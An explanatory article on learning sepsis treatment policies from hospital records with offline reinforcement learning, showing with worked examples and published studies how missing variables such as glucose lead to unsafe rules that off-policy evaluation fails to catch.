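# Learned treatment policies that stop care when a vital sign is dangerous: how variables missing from the data produce unsafe rules, and how to find them before deployment

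## How a treatment policy is learned from hospital records

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions, can learn a rule for treating patients from records of how earlier patients fared. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) derived such a rule from simulated sepsis patients. The rule stopped all treatment while a patient's blood glucose was dangerously low. The training data contained no glucose readings, and the vital signs they did contain were normal.

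### Sepsis and its treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs (WHO, *Sepsis*, 2024). Pan, Deng and colleagues (*Sepsis*, 2026) cite a model-based estimate of 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths worldwide in 2021. In septic shock, the most severe form, blood pressure falls so far that the organs receive too little blood.

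Clinicians treat the infection with antibiotics or other antimicrobials, and support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend giving antimicrobials ideally within an hour when shock is possible or sepsis is probable. For patients whose organs receive too little blood, they suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, then vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. The initial target for mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure over a heartbeat, is 65 mmHg, or 60 to 65 mmHg in patients aged 65 and over. The guidelines also recommend starting insulin once blood glucose reaches 180 mg/dL, so a team treating sepsis already monitors glucose.

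Much of this advice is based on weak evidence. SCCM rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate for the 65 mmHg target, low for the fluid volume, and very low for the one-hour limit for antimicrobials. *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice* (Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond, 2026) notes that only a minority of the recommendations are supported by randomised trials. Clinicians still rely largely on judgement to decide how much fluid a particular patient needs and when to start the vasopressor. Hospitals hold thousands of records of these decisions and their outcomes, so it is natural to try to learn from them.

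### One patient in three time steps

An algorithm needs those records in a fixed form. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, took 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records, and cut each stay into four-hour intervals. They sorted fluid doses into five levels and vasopressor doses into five levels, which gives 25 possible treatments per interval. An invented patient shows what the result looks like:

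| Hours | State (a few of its measurements) | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | MAP 54, heart rate 125 | high fluids, no vasopressor | 0 |
| 4–8 | MAP 58, heart rate 118 | low fluids, medium vasopressor | 0 |
| 8–12 | MAP 67, heart rate 96 | no fluids, low vasopressor | +100 |

The state is the set of measurements the algorithm has for one interval, and the action is the treatment given in that interval. The reward is a number that scores the outcome. Here it is zero until the end of the stay, when it is +100 because the patient survived. It would have been −100 if the patient had died. A policy is a rule that specifies which treatment to give in each state, or the probability of giving each one. The clinicians' policy is the pattern of decisions that produced the records, and the learned policy is the rule the algorithm produces.

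A policy's value is the average total reward that patients would receive under it. Most studies discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 per step, so one patient's total is $R=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma=0.95$, the invented patient's +100 arrives two steps after the start and counts as about 90. In the cohort of Gottesman and colleagues, 21% of patients died and the average stay lasted 13 intervals, so the value of the clinicians' policy is roughly $0.95^{13}\times(79-21)\approx 30$.

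One assumption makes all of this tractable. The Markov assumption holds that the current state and action carry everything in the patient's history that helps to predict the next state:

$$P(s_{t+1}\mid \text{whole history})=P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

For the invented patient, a forecast made at hour 8 may use the third row of the table but must ignore the first two. That is reasonable only if the third row contains enough information. A pressure of 67 after four hours on a vasopressor is clinically different from a pressure of 67 with no drug, but the two look the same in a state that omits the earlier dose. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that one can always add a summary of the past to the state. Choosing the summary is harder, since it might be the last dose, the total dose so far, or the time of every dose.

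The learned policy depends a good deal on how patients' measurements are grouped into states. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the measurements into 100 clusters, treated each cluster as a state and learned a policy. They then repeated the procedure four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters instead of 100, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%.

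### Learning from fixed records

A program can learn a board game by trying moves, including bad ones, and seeing what happens. Experimenting like this on septic patients would be dangerous, and *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) states that "unsafe exploration is unacceptable". Healthcare algorithms therefore mostly learn offline, from recorded decisions and outcomes, without trying anything new. Offline learning produced the AI Clinician, a well-known policy for fluids and vasopressors. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to steroid doses in 24-hour steps.

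The simplest offline method builds a model of patients by counting. For each state $s$ and treatment $a$, it divides the number of times that patients moved on to state $s'$ by the number of times that clinicians gave $a$ in $s$:

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

Suppose clinicians gave a vasopressor on 40 occasions to patients in a low-pressure state. By the next interval, the patient had normal pressure in 28 cases, still had low pressure in 8 and had died in 4, so the model assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. On 20 other occasions clinicians withheld the drug, and the counts were 6, 8 and 6, which give probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

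Policy iteration then searches for the best policy inside this model by alternating between two steps, evaluation and improvement. To keep the arithmetic short, let death score −1 and survival +1, drop the discounting, and fix the value of the normal-pressure state at 0.8. Start with the policy of withholding the vasopressor. Its value $V$ in the low-pressure state must satisfy

$$V = 0.3(0.8)+0.4V+0.3(-1),$$

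which gives $V=-0.1$. That is the evaluation step. The improvement step works out what would happen if the patient received the drug for one interval and the old policy applied afterwards: $0.7(0.8)+0.2(-0.1)+0.1(-1)=0.44$. This beats −0.1, so the policy switches to giving the drug. A fresh evaluation puts the new policy's value at 0.575. Withholding the drug for one interval would now score only 0.17, so nothing changes and the procedure stops. With hundreds of states, the same two steps run over all of them together.

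The learned policy is the best one *for the model*. Whether it is also good for patients depends on whether the 0.7 and the 0.3 reflect the drug's effect or which patients received it.

Even when no variable is missing, counting also cannot evaluate a treatment that clinicians never tried on similar patients. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The data held no untreated patients of similar severity for comparison, and the algorithm rated the untried option above the treatments with known bad results.

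### Two ways to score a policy from old records

Before a learned policy is used on patients, someone has to estimate how well it would do, using records generated under a different policy. This is called off-policy evaluation, and it has two main kinds.

Importance sampling reweights the recorded patients. Those whose treatment resembles what the learned policy would have given count for more, and the others count for less. Write $\pi_e$ for the learned policy and $\pi_b$ for the clinicians' policy. The weight of patient $n$ is a product over that patient's time steps, and weighted importance sampling takes the weighted average of the outcomes:

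$$w_n=\prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

The plain version divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights.

An example with two invented patients shows this behaviour. Patient A survived ($R=+1$) and patient B died ($R=-1$), each after two intervals. Both began in the same state, where clinicians chose fluids half the time and a vasopressor half the time, while the learned policy picks the vasopressor with probability 0.9. A received the vasopressor, so the ratio of the learned policy's probability to the clinicians' is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. B received fluids, so the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In the second interval, A received a treatment that the learned policy chooses twice as often as clinicians did (0.8 against 0.4), and B received one that both choose equally often. Multiplying each patient's two ratios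 gives weights of 3.6 for A and 0.2 for B. Plain importance sampling gives (3.6 − 0.2)/2 = 1.7, which is impossible because no patient can score above 1. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead and gives 3.4/3.8, or about 0.89. The clinicians' average is 0, so the learned policy looks far better, almost entirely because of patient A.

The same problem occurs on a larger scale in real cohorts. If the learned policy allows only one treatment per state, a single treatment that differs from the policy's choice sets a patient's weight to zero for the whole stay. Of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test data, an average of 25 kept a weight above zero. This number is called the effective sample size. Those patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 intervals against 13 in the full data. Even under a policy that always copied the clinicians' most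 common choice, only 167 patients kept a weight above zero.

When the same researchers evaluated policies with a weighted form of importance sampling, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than all the others. The only patients whose care matched it were those clinicians had seen no need to treat, and they were already at lower risk. This kind of evaluation can therefore give a high score to withdrawing care even when that is plainly absurd.

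Model-based evaluation avoids the shortage of matching patients. It runs the learned policy inside a model of patients estimated from the records, such as the table of counts above, and averages the simulated outcomes. Its estimates vary much less from sample to sample, but every error in the model carries over into them. Gottesman and colleagues obtained a model-based value of about 70 for their learned policy. On their scale, a ward with average stays and no deaths would score about 50, so the model was in effect predicting that nobody would die and that everyone would leave much sooner.

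Doubly robust methods combine importance sampling with a model to make the estimate less variable. In the same experiments, the learned policy appeared to outperform the clinicians under a doubly robust estimator, but not under an estimator that used no model. The model probably overestimated the policy's performance, and some of that error carried over into the doubly robust estimate.

### The assumption that all these methods share

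A hidden variable is a fact about the patient that affects the outcome but is missing from the state. If it also influenced what the clinicians did, it produces hidden confounding, where the records mix the effect of the treatment with the effect of the reason for giving it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) give the standard example in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. Severely ill septic patients may receive fluids earlier than healthier ones and still do worse because they were sicker from the start. An analysis that leaves out how sick they were will associate early fluids with harm.

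Learning and evaluating a policy from records both require the state to include everything that influenced the clinicians' decisions and also affects the outcome. More formally, among patients in the same state, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how each patient would have fared under the alternatives.

In the counted model, $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ is a frequency among the patients whom clinicians chose to give $a$. Policy iteration relies on the assumption when it treats this frequency as the chance of $s'$ if *any* patient in state $s$ received $a$. Importance sampling relies on it when dividing by $\pi_b(a\mid s)$. The weight corrects for the clinicians' preferences only as far as $\pi_b(a\mid s)$ describes them. If they were also reacting to glucose, dividing by a probability that depends on the recorded state alone gives the wrong weight. Adding more patients makes the estimates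 more precise but does not correct these errors.

Agreement between two methods does not settle the matter either. Zhao advises treating it as a diagnostic and warns that the estimators still share their assumptions. The same review cautions against taking a Markov model as proof that there is no confounding. The recorded state can still be missing variables when the model is written as $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$.

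In intensive care, the assumption that the records contain every confounder is hard to believe in its strict form. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI tools for sepsis, calls it "rarely true" and mentions that clinicians' gestalt, their overall impression of a patient, shapes decisions but never enters the record. A small amount of unmeasured confounding need not ruin a result, but the records alone cannot show how much there is. As Gottesman and colleagues stress, no statistic computed from the records can establish that every confounder is present. The case for the assumption has to rest on knowledge of the disease and of how clinicians work.

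### Questions to ask of any such study

The 2019 guidelines, a short comment in *Nature Medicine*, give readers three questions to ask about these problems. The first is whether the algorithm had access to all the variables that influenced the clinicians' decisions. The guidelines point out that neither a clinician nor an algorithm can dose a vasopressor well without knowing about the patient's heart condition and the events of the past 24 hours. People who treat the disease can answer the question by reviewing the list of variables. That would probably have been enough for the simulated sepsis policy, because an intensive-care doctor would notice that glucose was missing from the list.

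The next question in the guidelines, "How big was that big data, really?", concerns the effective sample size. This tends to be larger when the learned policy stays close to what clinicians already do, so Gottesman and colleagues conclude that the approach is most reliable for refining existing practice and less so for discovering new treatments. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, a review of a neighbouring field, calls for reporting the effective sample size with every off-policy estimate and for policies to abstain where clinicians' decisions offer no support. The review reports that nobody has yet tested these requirements in that field.

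Finally, a policy may not behave as intended on future patients. Even when the data include every relevant variable and the evaluation is perfect, a badly chosen reward can cause harm. For example, a policy rewarded only for reaching blood-pressure targets may give too much vasopressor and cause long-term harm. Mistakes in data processing can also corrupt the reward. A policy that suits one hospital may fail in another, or in the same hospital a year later once standards of care have changed.

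Seven years later, researchers still do not routinely run the checks that would answer these questions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment in a registry of 129,000 patients, examined three highly cited clinical papers, two of them published after the guidelines. None of the three reported the confirming evaluation that the study lists first on its checklist.

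## Theory: why a missing variable teaches the wrong rule

A variable missing from the state can do harm in two ways. Hidden confounding makes a treatment's recorded results misleading, because clinicians used the missing variable to decide who received the treatment. State aliasing means the policy cannot distinguish patients who need different care. A better estimate can remove the bias from hidden confounding, but state aliasing remains even when every estimate is correct. The same missing variable often causes both problems, so an example with invented numbers helps to show each one separately.

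### When the dangerous sign is hidden

In an invented example, 1,000 sepsis patients all have normal blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen, and the state contains only these three measurements. Glucose is normal in 900 patients and dangerously low in 100. The clinicians can see the glucose readings and must decide whether to stop or continue treatment. Stopping scores +1 for a patient with normal glucose, who goes home, and −1 for a patient with low glucose, who dies. Continuing scores 0.85 for every patient. The clinicians stop treatment in 95% of the patients with normal glucose and, by mistake, in 5% of those with low glucose.

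| Glucose | Patients | Treatment stopped | Treatment continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 900 | 855 (all survive) | 45 |
| Low | 100 | 5 (all die) | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 (855 survive) | 140 |

The algorithm has only the data in the bottom row, where stopping succeeded in 855 of 860 cases (99.4%), for an average score of 0.988. Continuing averaged 0.85, so the algorithm learns to stop. But if every patient stopped treatment, only 900 of the 1,000 would survive and the average score would be 0.80, so continuing for everyone would have been better.

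The 99.4% figure is correct for the patients whose treatment clinicians chose to stop. Those clinicians had checked glucose first and kept nearly all the dangerous cases on treatment, whereas the learned policy stops treatment without checking glucose.

Off-policy evaluation has the same error. Clinicians stopped treatment in 86% of these patients, so importance sampling gives each patient whose treatment they stopped a weight of 1/0.86, and the estimate is again 0.988. Model-based evaluation uses the same counts and gives the same estimate. The clinicians' average is 0.969, so the learned policy appears better than theirs. The effective sample size is 860, high enough that it doesn't reveal the problem either. Oberst and Sontag give a similar explanation for their simulated policy. Low glucose was rare, and a model without glucose or diabetes data associated the combination of normal visible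 signs and stopping treatment with discharge.

### The same rule from an unbiased estimate

Suppose the value of continuing is instead 0.70, perhaps because a longer stay in intensive care carries more risk. Suppose also that the data come from a trial that assigned patients to stop or continue treatment by coin toss, so there is no confounding. Stopping has the higher average value, 0.80 compared with 0.70, so the algorithm still stops treatment for everyone, and the 100 patients with low glucose die.

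The estimates are correct this time, and stopping for everyone has the highest average score among policies that cannot use glucose. A policy that can use glucose would stop for 900 patients, continue for 100, and score 0.97. This problem is called state aliasing, or perceptual aliasing in the older literature. *Perseus* (2011), a paper on planning with incomplete observations, describes it as situations that give an agent similar sensor readings but require different actions.

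The size of each fault can be worked out from three policy values:

| Value of continuing | Best policy with glucose | Best policy without glucose | Policy learned from the clinicians' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.985 | 0.85 (continue) | 0.80 (stop) |
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.80 (stop) | 0.80 (stop) |

State aliasing accounts for the loss between the first two policies, which is 0.135 in the upper row and 0.17 in the lower. Hidden confounding accounts for the loss between the last two, which is 0.05 in the upper row and zero in the lower. In the lower row, hidden confounding still inflates the estimate from 0.80 to 0.988, but it does not change the choice.

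So seeing a policy stop treatment at low glucose is not enough to tell which fault caused it. Adding glucose to the state would fix both faults, while a statistical correction for confounding would help only the patients in the upper row.

### When the sign is visible but severity is hidden

A policy can also go wrong when the state includes the dangerous vital sign. Suppose that 1,000 patients all have low blood pressure and the decision is whether to give a vasopressor. The state includes blood pressure but not the severity of the illness. Half the patients are mild cases and half severe, and clinicians give the drug to 20% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones.

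| Severity | Received the drug | Deaths | Did not receive it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Severe | 450 | 225 (50%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Total | 550 | 230 (42%) | 450 | 80 (18%) |

The drug lowers mortality in both groups. Yet in the totals in the bottom row, 42% of the patients who received it died, against 18% of those who did not. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An algorithm that has only the totals learns to withhold vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure. Under the clinicians' policy, 31% of the 1,000 patients died. The learned rule would raise that to 45%, or 140 more deaths, while giving everyone the drug would lower it to 27.5%.

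Both examples follow from one pair of formulas, which da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, set side by side. Write $u$ for the hidden variable and $\text{do}(a)$ for giving treatment $a$ to everyone in state $s$, whatever the clinicians would have chosen:

$$E[R\mid s,a]=\sum_u E[R\mid s,a,u]\,P(u\mid s,a)$$

$$E[R\mid s,\text{do}(a)]=\sum_u E[R\mid s,a,u]\,P(u\mid s)$$

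The first line is the average in the records, and the second is the average that a new policy would produce. They differ only in how they weight the hidden groups. Severe cases make up 82% of the patients who received the drug, so their 50% mortality largely determines the recorded average. Severe cases are only half of all patients, and weighting them by that share lowers the average mortality to 27.5%. In the glucose example, patients with low glucose are 10% of the ward but only 0.6% of those who stopped treatment.

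In the severity example, mild and severe cases need the same drug, so there is no state aliasing. A policy without access to severity could still treat everyone correctly if it were learned from unbiased estimates. The unsafe rule that biased estimates produce is also easier to catch. An intensive-care doctor would question a policy that withholds vasopressors at low blood pressure, whereas stopping treatment when every visible sign is normal looks sensible.

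A no-treatment policy scored best in the study by Gottesman and colleagues, and *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) points out that several sepsis studies gave a high estimated value to using no drugs. Hidden confounding is a likely reason, though the paper also lists small effective samples and badly chosen rewards among the problems in this area of research.

In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much missing variables harm policies learned from real records. They learned fluid and vasopressor policies from more than 33,000 intensive-care stays, removing 14 variables such as age, weight and diagnosis from the training data but keeping them for the evaluation. The score of a standard offline method fell from 68.2 to 59.3, and that of a model that imitated the clinicians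 fell from 65.4 to 59.6. Imitation does not use outcomes, so its loss must come mostly from the missing information rather than from confounding. This suggests that lost information also accounts for a good part of the offline method's larger drop. The comparison is rough, since the two methods differ in other ways.

### Why more patients do not help

Unlike the ward in the glucose example, a second invented ward has no hidden variable. There, any patient with normal visible signs has a 99.4% chance of surviving without further treatment. Clinicians stop treatment in 86% of these patients for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as a shortage of beds. Continuing treatment is again worth 0.85.

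The two wards produce the same records. In both, 86% of patients stop treatment and 99.4% of those survive, while those who continue treatment average 0.85. But stopping treatment for everyone is worth 0.80 in the first ward and 0.988 in the second, so the right decision differs. Records from a million more patients would not distinguish the wards. In causal inference, the policy's value is called "not identifiable" because the records are compatible with more than one value.

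No statistic computed from the records can rule out a hidden confounder, because the statistic would have the same value in both wards.

Pace and colleagues use a similar pair of "worlds" and call the uncertainty between them *delphic*, meaning ambiguous. They divide the variance of a policy's estimated value into parts due to chance in the patients' outcomes, limited data, and delphic uncertainty, which is disagreement among models that all fit the records equally well. In a sepsis simulator with the patients' diabetes hidden, more data reduced the part due to limited data but not the delphic part. The delphic part grew as the clinicians' decisions depended more strongly on diabetes.

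*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) constructs two models in which a patient can earn one point per time step over $H$ steps. The models generate identical data, but the value of a new policy differs between them by $2\varepsilon H$. Here $\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and ½ and sets how strongly past decisions depended on the hidden variable. With ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.49$, the difference is 9.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference shrinks with weaker confounding and grows with longer stays. This is a worst case, designed to show what the data cannot rule out, and a typical hospital dataset may be much less misleading.

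Choosing between the wards requires information from outside the records. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) makes the broader point that the effect of an action generally cannot be identified from the observed variables without further causal assumptions or auxiliary information.

An instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only through the action, can help reveal the action's true effect. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) illustrates this with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so an algorithm may learn that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs also change prices but have no direct effect on demand, so the price changes they cause reveal the true effect of price on sales. A hospital equivalent might be which doctor was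 on duty, if that affected the treatment and nothing else. Checking that condition requires knowledge of how the hospital works.

Without an instrument or something like it, the data can justify only a range of estimates. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how assuming a limit on the influence of unrecorded factors, such as a doctor's intuition, gives upper and lower bounds in place of a single estimate.

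### When a patient's history can stand in for the missing variable

A variable that nobody recorded may still have left traces. Suppose that 20% of patients have a hidden trait that makes a vasopressor less effective. After a dose, pressure stays low 60% of the time in patients with the trait and 30% of the time in the others. One failed dose raises the probability of the trait from 20% to 33%:

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.6}{0.2\times 0.6+0.8\times 0.3}=\frac{0.12}{0.36}$$

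A second failure raises the probability to 50%, a third to 67% and a fourth to 80%. A policy that keeps a record of the four failures can treat this patient differently from a new patient with the same blood pressure. Planning methods such as the one in *Perseus* store these probabilities as a "belief" and use it to choose actions. Other methods keep a memory of past observations and actions, which *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) presents as the way to avoid perceptual aliasing.

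This works when the hidden variable persists and affects something visible, as diabetes may. It does not work for a glucose level that fell in the past hour and has not yet changed any other sign.

The clinicians' earlier decisions are a more misleading clue. In the glucose example, they continued treatment in 140 patients with normal visible signs, 95 of whom (68%) had low glucose. If low glucose persists, continued treatment at one step is therefore a strong hint of danger at the next, and an algorithm with memory can learn to rely on it. But once the learned policy makes the decisions, continued treatment no longer means that a clinician saw a low reading, so the hint is useless. This helps to explain why Pace and colleagues warn that policies with access to the full history are equally prone to confounding bias. A longer history can recover hidden information, but it also increases the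 mismatch between the recorded patients and those the new policy will treat.

Missing variables that persist between steps can lead to wrong rules even when clinicians ignored them. da Costa Cunha and colleagues note that without confounding, the recorded effect of an action equals its true effect. This holds for a single step among the patients the clinicians treated, but a new policy changes which patients reach each state. Suppose the state omits past antibiotics, and most recorded patients with normal vital signs had finished a full course. A policy that ends antibiotics early will produce patients whose signs are just as normal but whose infection is still active, and the recorded discharge rate will not apply to them. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, makes the general point that when the state is incomplete, the transition probabilities depend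 on the policy in use.

Kausik and colleagues prove that a hidden variable can make fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method of off-policy evaluation, badly underestimate a policy's value even with unlimited data. In their example, neither the clinicians nor the new policy uses the hidden variable, and the new policy is never more than twice as likely as the clinicians to make a given choice. The new policy's true value grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the estimate grows only with the logarithm of that number.

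They also identify a favourable case, in which the hidden variable stays fixed for the whole stay, as a genetic condition does. Their method groups patients by how they respond over time, evaluates the policy within each group and averages the results, weighted by group size. The estimate converges to the true value as the number of patients grows. In a sepsis simulator that hid whether patients had diabetes, the method clearly outperformed evaluation that ignored the hidden trait.

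The conditions are strict. The trait must noticeably change how patients respond in situations that occur often, and the records must be long. The simulated patients had 60 time steps each, while the real sepsis stays in the study by Gottesman and colleagues averaged 13. The proof also requires patients to keep moving among states until the pattern of movement settles. Hospital stays probably don't meet this condition, because they end in discharge or death.

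### Variables in the records but not at the bedside

Sometimes the historical data include a variable that the finished tool can't use. A hospital may exclude socioeconomic information from a decision aid to prevent discrimination, or a test result may arrive too late. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova named this problem *runtime confounding* in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020), which deals with single predictions. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues extend it in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) to sequences of treatments, where an early decision also changes the patient's later states.

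A tempting shortcut is to delete the unavailable variable before training, which Kim and colleagues describe as common practice. Doing so turns a recorded confounder into a hidden one. They instead keep the variable for estimation and bar only the policy from using it. Each step of the importance weight becomes

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid \text{history available at the bedside})}{\pi_b(a_t\mid \text{full recorded history})}$$

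In the glucose example, patients who stopped treatment get a weight of 1/0.95 if their glucose was normal and 1/0.05, or 20, if it was low. The 855 survivors then count as 900 and the five deaths as 100, so the estimated value of stopping is (900 − 100)/1,000 = 0.80, which is the true value. Continuing has a value of 0.85, so the algorithm now chooses to continue, which is safer. The finished policy can still be used without a glucose reading.

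The main theorem shows that the learned policy falls short of the best policy with full information by at most the sum of two terms. The first is estimation error, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of patients. The second is the value of the withheld variable to the decision, which more data can't reduce. In the glucose example, this is the loss of 0.135 or 0.17 from state aliasing. Kim and colleagues can estimate this loss because the records include the variable. They learn one policy with the variable and one without it on part of the data, then compare the two on the rest. A large enough difference may justify collecting the variable at the bedside.

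The simulations show the two faults separately. In artificial data with 20 available variables and three withheld ones, stronger confounding lowered the value of policies learned by the shortcut and made their confidence intervals very unreliable, while the corrected method stayed close to a policy with full information. In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, the correction changed little, but giving the policy the disease subtype raised its value by about 6 points. The five other withheld variables added almost nothing. The procedure for choosing variables often missed the subtype's benefit, selecting it in only 59% of runs even when including it carried no penalty.

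All of this evidence comes from simulations. The method still requires the records to contain every confounder, and clinicians must have tried every treatment at least occasionally in every kind of patient. In the glucose example, the correction depends entirely on the five times clinicians mistakenly stopped treatment at low glucose. If they had never made that mistake, there would be no deaths to reweight, the same formula would put the value of stopping at 0.90, and the algorithm would again choose to stop.

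## A simulated sepsis ward where the policy stops treatment at low glucose

As in a real hospital stay, each simulated patient in Oberst and Sontag's experiment goes through multiple decisions, up to 20, and each one changes the patient's condition before the next. The simulator also lets researchers run the learned policy on new simulated patients and count how many die, a test that would be unethical in a hospital.

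### The rules of the ward

Each patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen concentration and blood glucose. Each sign takes one of a few levels, such as low, normal or high. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose more likely to fluctuate. At every time step, the clinicians can switch antibiotics, a vasopressor and mechanical ventilation on or off, which gives eight combinations.

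A patient goes home only when all four signs are normal and all three treatments are off, and dies when three or more signs are abnormal. The reward is +1 for a discharge, −1 for a death, and 0 for a patient still on the ward after 20 steps. An average score of 0.31 therefore means that discharges outnumber deaths by roughly 31 per 100 patients.

Under these rules, every discharge in the records comes with a decision to stop treatment. Low glucose alone never kills a patient, but it prevents discharge and counts toward the three abnormal signs that cause death. The ward has no treatment for low glucose, such as a glucose infusion. *POPCORN* (2020), a later policy-learning study that uses the same simulator, calls it a "coarse physiological model".

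Oberst and Sontag wanted the recorded care to be good, so they gave the simulated clinicians unrealistically complete information. They computed the clinicians' policy by policy iteration, using the simulator's true probabilities and every variable, including diabetes. They then replaced 5% of the policy's decisions with a random alternative to add some variety to the records, and simulated 1,000 patients.

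### Learning without glucose or diabetes

Next they deleted glucose and diabetes from the records. This cut the number of distinct states from 1,440 to 144, so each state available to the algorithm combined ten that behave differently in the simulator. They estimated the probability of each transition by counting transitions in the reduced records, then ran policy iteration on the estimated model.

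As a precaution, Oberst and Sontag set up the model so that any treatment the clinicians had never given in a particular state would be fatal there, and they confirmed that the learned policy never chose such a treatment. This rules out the fault that Gottesman and colleagues found in real records, where the algorithm recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients because hardly anyone had tried it. In the simulated ward, clinicians had stopped treatment in patients with the same visible signs, usually with good results.

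### The patient with low glucose

Oberst and Sontag compared recorded stays with the model's predictions and picked out one simulated patient who had died under the clinicians' care. The patient's glucose was dangerously low at several steps, including the 5th, 7th, 8th and 11th, but the learned policy would still have stopped all treatment. In all five of the model's replays of the stay under the learned policy, the patient was discharged quickly.

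The patient's heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen were normal, so the model predicted the result of stopping treatment from the records of all patients with the same normal signs whose treatment clinicians had stopped. Most of them had no diabetes and normal glucose, so they met the full conditions for discharge and went home. The clinicians could also see glucose and had good reason to keep treating patients whose reading was low, which raised the recorded discharge rate further. Policy iteration then rated stopping far above continuing, because a patient still on any treatment cannot be discharged at that step.

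The simulator applies the full rule, so a patient with low glucose stays on the ward when treatment stops, without antibiotics, vasopressor or ventilator. The patient already has one of the three abnormal signs that together cause death, and will die if two more appear. The learned model has no glucose variable, so it cannot represent this for an individual patient. Its only trace of low glucose is the same slightly lower discharge rate for every patient with three normal signs.

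The low glucose readings come from the recorded stay. The replays contain no glucose values, so they cannot show how glucose would have changed under the learned policy. Oberst and Sontag also trace only this one patient. They do not count how many deaths under the learned policy followed a decision to stop treatment at low glucose, so the example explains how the policy can fail but not how much of its poor overall result has this cause.

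### Good scores for a harmful policy

Oberst and Sontag first evaluated the policy from the old records, as a hospital would have to. The policy scored higher than the clinicians under both weighted importance sampling and model-based evaluation. But when they ran it on 1,000 new simulated patients, it did much worse than the clinicians.

An appendix reports 100 repeats of the whole experiment, each with new patients. It also reports a version in which the algorithm had the full state, including glucose and diabetes. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the range that covers 95% of the runs.

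| | Glucose and diabetes deleted | Full state |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' policy | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) |
| Learned policy, model-based estimate | 0.81 (0.57 to 0.96) | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.73) |
| Learned policy, weighted importance sampling on the training patients | 0.61 (−0.42 to 0.99) | 0.58 (−0.23 to 0.92) |
| Learned policy, weighted importance sampling on 1,000 other patients | 0.32 (−0.92 to 0.99) | −0.04 (−0.94 to 0.80) |
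| Learned policy, result on new patients | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.05) | −0.19 (−0.41 to 0.00) |

With the two variables deleted, the model-based estimate implies that at least 81 patients in 100 would be discharged and fewer than 10 would die. Deaths actually outnumbered discharges by about 27 per 100 patients. A single unlucky run cannot explain this result, because the top of the learned policy's range, 0.05, is far below the bottom of the clinicians' range.

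Model-based evaluation gave a wrong estimate of the policy's value because it used the same model in which policy iteration had searched for the highest-value policy. No simulated patient in that model can have low glucose, so the evaluation could not detect the harm of stopping treatment in such a patient. Running more simulations would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

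Weighted importance sampling uses real outcomes from the ward, but it, too, compares patients only by their visible signs. Clinicians kept some patients on treatment because their glucose was low, whereas the learned policy would have stopped it. Because of this mismatch, the patients whose outcomes would have revealed the danger get almost no weight in the average.

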